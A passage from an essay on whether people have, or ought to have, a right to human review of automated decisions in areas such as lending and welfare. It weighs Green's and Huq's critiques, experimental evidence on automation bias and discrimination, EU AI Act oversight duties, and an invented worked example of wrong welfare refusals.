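Data protection authorities from around the world agreed on a similar list in September 2025. The factors in the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) include whether overseers can act independently without fear of repercussions, and whether they know if their job is to check a decision, respond to a recommendation or weigh the AI's output alongside other information. Overseers also need expertise, training, a reasonable workload and,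 where appropriate, access to the person affected. Employers should judge them on their diligence rather than the outcomes they reach, which would rule out the insurance instructions in the AP's example. The resolution isn't binding, and the US Federal Trade Commission abstained.

The Assembly considers oversight unlikely to be meaningful if a person can seek recourse only after feeling the effects of a decision. This is stricter than Article 22's exceptions, which allow recourse to come that late. But the Assembly accepts that speed or volume sometimes makes it impracticable to check every decision, and suggests analysing samples instead. Sampling can reveal a faulty system, but it does not help an applicant whose case isn't in the sample.

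### Reviewing a case and overseeing a system

The resolution distinguishes human oversight, which takes place throughout the decision-making process, from human review, in which someone reconsiders a decision afterwards and the person affected can give their view. The organisation is responsible for oversight, while an individual may be able to demand a review.

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include most systems that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Their makers must design them so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. The Act separately requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The AP notes that the aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety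 and fundamental rights. These conditions resemble WP251's, but Article 14 doesn't give a refused borrower a right to have anyone reconsider her application. A bank's supervisors could do their job well, watching error rates and intervening when something looks wrong, without ever opening her file.

The Act originally scheduled this duty to apply to such systems from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement is in a separate package from the proposed changes to the GDPR.

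### "Made by a person"

Principle 2 gives a right to individuals, so it should be compared with review of a person's own case, and supervising the system well isn't enough to satisfy it. The regulators' criteria also suggest that a person has "made" a determination only if they could have reached a different one and had the information, competence and time to know when they should.

The bank's confirming clerk fails this standard. A loan officer passes if they read the file, can phone the applicant and can grant the loan, even if they usually agree with the score. An officer who has three minutes per file and needs a manager's signature to depart from the score is a borderline case. The bank's records of what such officers do would matter more than their job description.

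The UGAI phrase may require more than Article 22 does. Under Article 22, a person's contribution has to be meaningful enough that the decision is no longer solely automated. The UGAI calls for a determination made by a person, and it isn't clear that someone who adds a little to a result mostly settled by the score has made that determination. CAIDP's rule that the algorithm must be supportive fits this reading well, although CAIDP proposed it for the Dutch guidance, not as an interpretation of principle 2.

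The criteria are harder to reconcile with the memorandum's human assessment after a failure. A crash investigator's report would seem to satisfy the memorandum. The investigator may have plenty of expertise, information and time, but usually lacks the authority that WP251 requires. Such a report seems unlikely to count as a final determination made by a person.

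## Does human review protect people, and should it be a right?

One kind of argument for a right to human determination is that a person can catch errors and unusual circumstances that a machine misses. The other is that people affected by a decision are owed someone who will hear them, give reasons and answer for the decision, whether or not this improves the results. Evidence about error rates can undermine the first kind of argument but has much less bearing on the second.

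HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, argues that human review improves decisions in bank lending. A scoring system can approve or refuse the clear cases at once and pass the unclear ones to risk analysts. The analysts can consider factors the algorithm overlooks, such as other collateral or a drop in income because the applicant is receiving parental benefits.

The human rights lawyer Yuval Shany puts more weight on dignity. In *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (2025), he observes that a machine can't feel empathy or regard someone as more than a collection of data points. A machine's authority over people may therefore conflict with their right to respect, which could justify a human rights norm against it. Shany adds that people may lose their right to an effective remedy if nobody can identify a human responsible for the harm. But he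 also thinks people will sometimes have good reason to demand AI, for example in healthcare, if it does better than humans.

Many authors combine the two arguments. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, links human oversight to non-discrimination, which is an outcome, as well as to accountability and empathy.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, bills, official guidance documents and texts about American risk assessment tools. Twenty of them restrict "solely" automated decisions, mostly following the GDPR, and twelve of those let people request human intervention afterwards. Another fourteen emphasise human discretion. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency's system has a high impact. The other seven require human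 involvement to be "meaningful".

Green argues that all three approaches assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, and that they mostly can't. Part of the problem is automation bias, or too much trust in a machine's output. London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges have often made the opposite mistake, overriding recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

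Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong. EDPS (2025), a report from the EU's data protection supervisor, lists the belief that explainable AI improves oversight as a common but mistaken assumption. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) adds that the causes of automation bias include motivation and workplace organisation, which the employer controls. Yet the Act makes only the system's maker responsible for enabling awareness of the bias. Green finds some promise in having reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

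An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to find its mistakes, even though judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

Green also argues that oversight rules legitimise bad systems. Detroit police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the software blamed the operators, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong about 96% of the time. Because the rules required a human to check the match, the people who chose the system could blame someone else.

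The Wisconsin Supreme Court similarly relied on human discretion in *State v. Loomis*. It allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But as Green points out, a score that can't change any sentence is useless. If scores do change sentences, the court needed to ask whether they were good enough.

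Green would instead make government agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would have to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and is trustworthy, and provide evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, only people should decide. If it needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm should do most of the deciding, and too much human involvement could make the decisions worse. In the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless experiments show that the algorithm helps them.

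This seems a better way to keep a bad system out of use than hoping a clerk will correct it. It doesn't settle what should happen when an approved system makes a mistake about someone. Green doubts that human intervention on request would help, because it gives people another chance to override an algorithm badly. But a person who asks for review may bring information that neither the algorithm nor its overseers had, and most research on overrides doesn't test that situation.

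### What happened when people reviewed recommendations

An experiment by the European Commission's research centre shows both the problem and this gap. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times, and was paid according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to repay.

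One group of professionals chose without help. A second group got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic, discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Those without an AI had tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this tendency, and the generic AI turned it into discrimination against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not remove bias by nationality. In the Commission's own account, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

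Blind deference to the AI doesn't explain the result. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. The generic AI influenced their choices fairly weakly, but enough to change which group was disadvantaged.

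The experiment was an online simulation with small payments, and some participants later questioned which characteristics the researchers had chosen to show. More importantly for a right to review, the professionals saw only information the AI also had. They couldn't phone an applicant or read a contract, so they lacked the main advantage of HIIG's risk analysts. The experiment tests whether people can correct an AI's judgement of the same facts, not whether they can use facts the AI never received.

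In an earlier experiment, in 2019, Green and Chen studied predictions about criminal defendants. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how participants read a pretrial file, with or without an algorithm's risk score, and then decided. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that participants who received the algorithm's advice made more accurate predictions than those who didn't, but did significantly worse than the algorithm alone, so giving people the last word reduced accuracy. However, this was a lab experiment, and real judges have to consider more than accuracy.

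Some results are more favourable to human reviewers. *Man and machine* cites a 2025 finding that a subset of judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. This shows that good human review is possible, but defendants can't count on getting it because they can't choose their judge.

The child welfare service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is a second example. Its staff use a score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. The score predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. Green acknowledges a 2020 evaluation by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. This is direct evidence for the argument from results, and it comes from real casework. But the evaluation covers only one agency, and the number of errors caught doesn't show how often staff overrode a correct score.

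Expertise alone may not make human review effective. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of bias in recruiting, cites evidence that experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a high-quality AI, apparently because they stopped paying attention. If so, reviewers may become less useful as systems improve. Most of this research concerns systems that give a person a single score or recommendation, so it is a weaker guide to AI agents that take many steps before a person reviews their work.

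### An invented example: 400 wrong refusals

Suppose a welfare office's software makes 10,000 decisions, of which 400 are wrong refusals. If one in five of the people wrongly refused asks for human review, the reviewers see 80 of the errors. If they reverse half of these, they correct 40 errors and leave 360. The table shows the results when these two rates vary.

| Assumptions | People wrongly refused who ask | Errors corrected | Errors left |
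|---|---|---|---|
| One in five asks; reviewers reverse half | 80 | 40 | 360 |
| Two in five ask; reviewers reverse half | 160 | 80 | 320 |
| One in five asks; reviewers reverse nine in ten | 80 | 72 | 328 |
| Two in five ask; reviewers reverse nine in ten | 160 | 144 | 256 |

If only one person in five asked for a review, even perfect reviewers would leave 320 errors uncorrected. Whether people ask depends on notice, time, confidence and money. Green adds that a slow review may come after the harm is done.

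The count of 40 corrections also leaves out the reviewers' own mistakes. Suppose the software correctly refused another 1,600 people, and one in five of them asks for review too. If reviewers wrongly approve 40 of those 320, the total number of errors is the same as before. The 40 people wrongly refused now get their benefit, but the office pays 40 others who don't qualify. Accuracy hasn't improved, but the office now bears those errors instead of the applicants. Many people would still call that an improvement, since losing a needed benefit is usually worse for a person than one undeserved payment is for the office.

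Human review can also add errors and favour the wealthy. *Psyche*'s "What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?" describes a hypothetical case in which wealthy parents lodge most of the objections to their children's low grades, and reviewers raise the grades even though they were right.

The welfare office could also improve its software. Preventing a tenth of the wrong refusals would avoid 40 errors, as many as the whole review process corrects in the starting case, without anyone having to request a review.

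### Huq's alternative

That comparison is close to the main objection in legal scholarship. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that even cases where human review seems necessary don't justify a general right to a human decision. The paper opens with one such case. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she could not get federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

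Huq writes about government decisions, mainly those made in large numbers with enough past data for good predictions. He argues that because people design every algorithm, a right to a human decision must mean a right to human judgement after the machine has classified someone. In a footnote, he writes that the UGAI's explanatory memorandum "awkwardly recognizes" this point about timing.

Huq counters the argument from results with evidence that algorithms often make fewer errors than people and that human overrides tend to add errors. His best-known example is federal sentencing, where the US Supreme Court in 2005 made the sentencing guidelines, in effect a very simple algorithm, advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies also found larger racial disparities. The differences between judges are weaker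 evidence than they look because, as Huq partly concedes, they aren't necessarily errors.

He expects review on request to do no better. Taylor would ask for it, but so would people the machine had rightly refused, and a reviewer can't easily tell them apart. If the system lacks a relevant fact about many applicants, the government should add that fact for everyone.

Huq also disputes the argument that people are owed a human decision whatever the results. A hurried official can humiliate people, and some welfare claimants might prefer a system that doesn't judge them. Human decisions can be as opaque as a machine's, and governments make many of them without giving reasons, whereas an algorithm's designers have built their reasons into it. Huq suspects that the demand for a human may be little more than an aesthetic preference, which later generations might not share.

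Huq's alternative is a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common standards of performance. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality. Huq presents the idea as tentative and excludes decisions that involve ethical judgement or have no measurable outcome to predict.

### Replies to Huq

Much of the disagreement is about how many decisions these exclusions cover. Green cites Huq and accepts that a general right to a human decision may be inadvisable, but thinks individual justice requires human judgement wherever a decision needs ethical or contextual analysis. Huq thinks welfare decisions often apply a fixed list of legal criteria, so a new fact from the claimant may be irrelevant. Green thinks officials in welfare offices, courts and schools constantly have to fit general rules to unusual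 circumstances.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) reply more directly to the claim that machines improve on flawed humans. They agree that people often review algorithms badly, but argue that automated decisions rely too much on what can be counted, and that this changes the decision itself. In the earlier example of the self-employed loan applicant, a well-calibrated system might predict defaults accurately among people who have been self-employed for eight months and still leave out her two-year contract. Huq would respond by adding a box for contracts to the form. That would help the next applicant with a contract, but the form would still omit circumstances that nobody foresaw.

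*The Regulatory Review*'s "A Right to a Better Decision" is more sympathetic to Huq. It interprets him as arguing that people should get better decisions, whether from humans or machines, and suggests that the public may one day call for AI to make decisions. If so, the dignity argument would weaken where it rests on how people feel, but its point about remedies would still hold because people would still need wrong decisions corrected.

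Huq's view is hardest to accept in Catherine Taylor's case. For Huq, the main question is whether the system that classified her was flawed, and an error in her case doesn't by itself mean that anyone wronged her. That may be right about the initial mistake, since no system is perfect, but it's much less plausible once she has pointed out the mistake and an official could correct it in a few minutes. At that point she is seeking a remedy, and Shany wants human rights law to protect her interest in getting one. Yet Shany also admits that individual complaints work poorly as a means of enforcement when the harms of AI are scattered and hard to see, which is a good reason to add Huq's systemic checks.

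### Which objections affect responsibility?

Objections about accuracy barely weaken the explanatory memorandum's emphasis on human responsibility. Poor overrides, sentencing disparities and undeserved appeals all bear on whether reviewers improve outcomes, but a welfare office can be responsible for a system whether or not it is accurate, and for a reviewer's mistakes.

Two other objections do affect it, the first being Green's point about blame. The memorandum doesn't specify which individuals are responsible, and the obvious candidate is whoever made the final determination. In Detroit that would have been the investigators, while the police chief and the software companies escaped blame. A human determination can therefore weaken accountability if it moves responsibility down to someone with little control over the system.

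The other is Huq's observation that human choices shape an algorithm long before it classifies anyone. Designers and agency heads can be responsible for decisions they never see, as a bank's directors can. Shany reports that Italy's 2025 AI law makes public officials ultimately responsible for decisions in which they use AI. A claimant then knows whom to hold responsible, but an official can be responsible for a decision without having understood it.

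Responsibility is a stronger argument for the right if it includes a duty to answer the person affected. Someone must then listen to Taylor, check the record, and either correct it or explain why not. This duty justifies review on request even if review doesn't reduce the overall number of errors. It doesn't justify having a person make the first decision in every case, or excuse an institution from testing its system.

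Huq objects that individual reviews take time away from such tests. The two do conflict, but only in part, and he accepts that individual reviews might help to diagnose faults in a system. If 30 of the welfare office's 40 corrected errors came from the same faulty database, the office could check its other refusals for that fault and find people who never asked for a review.
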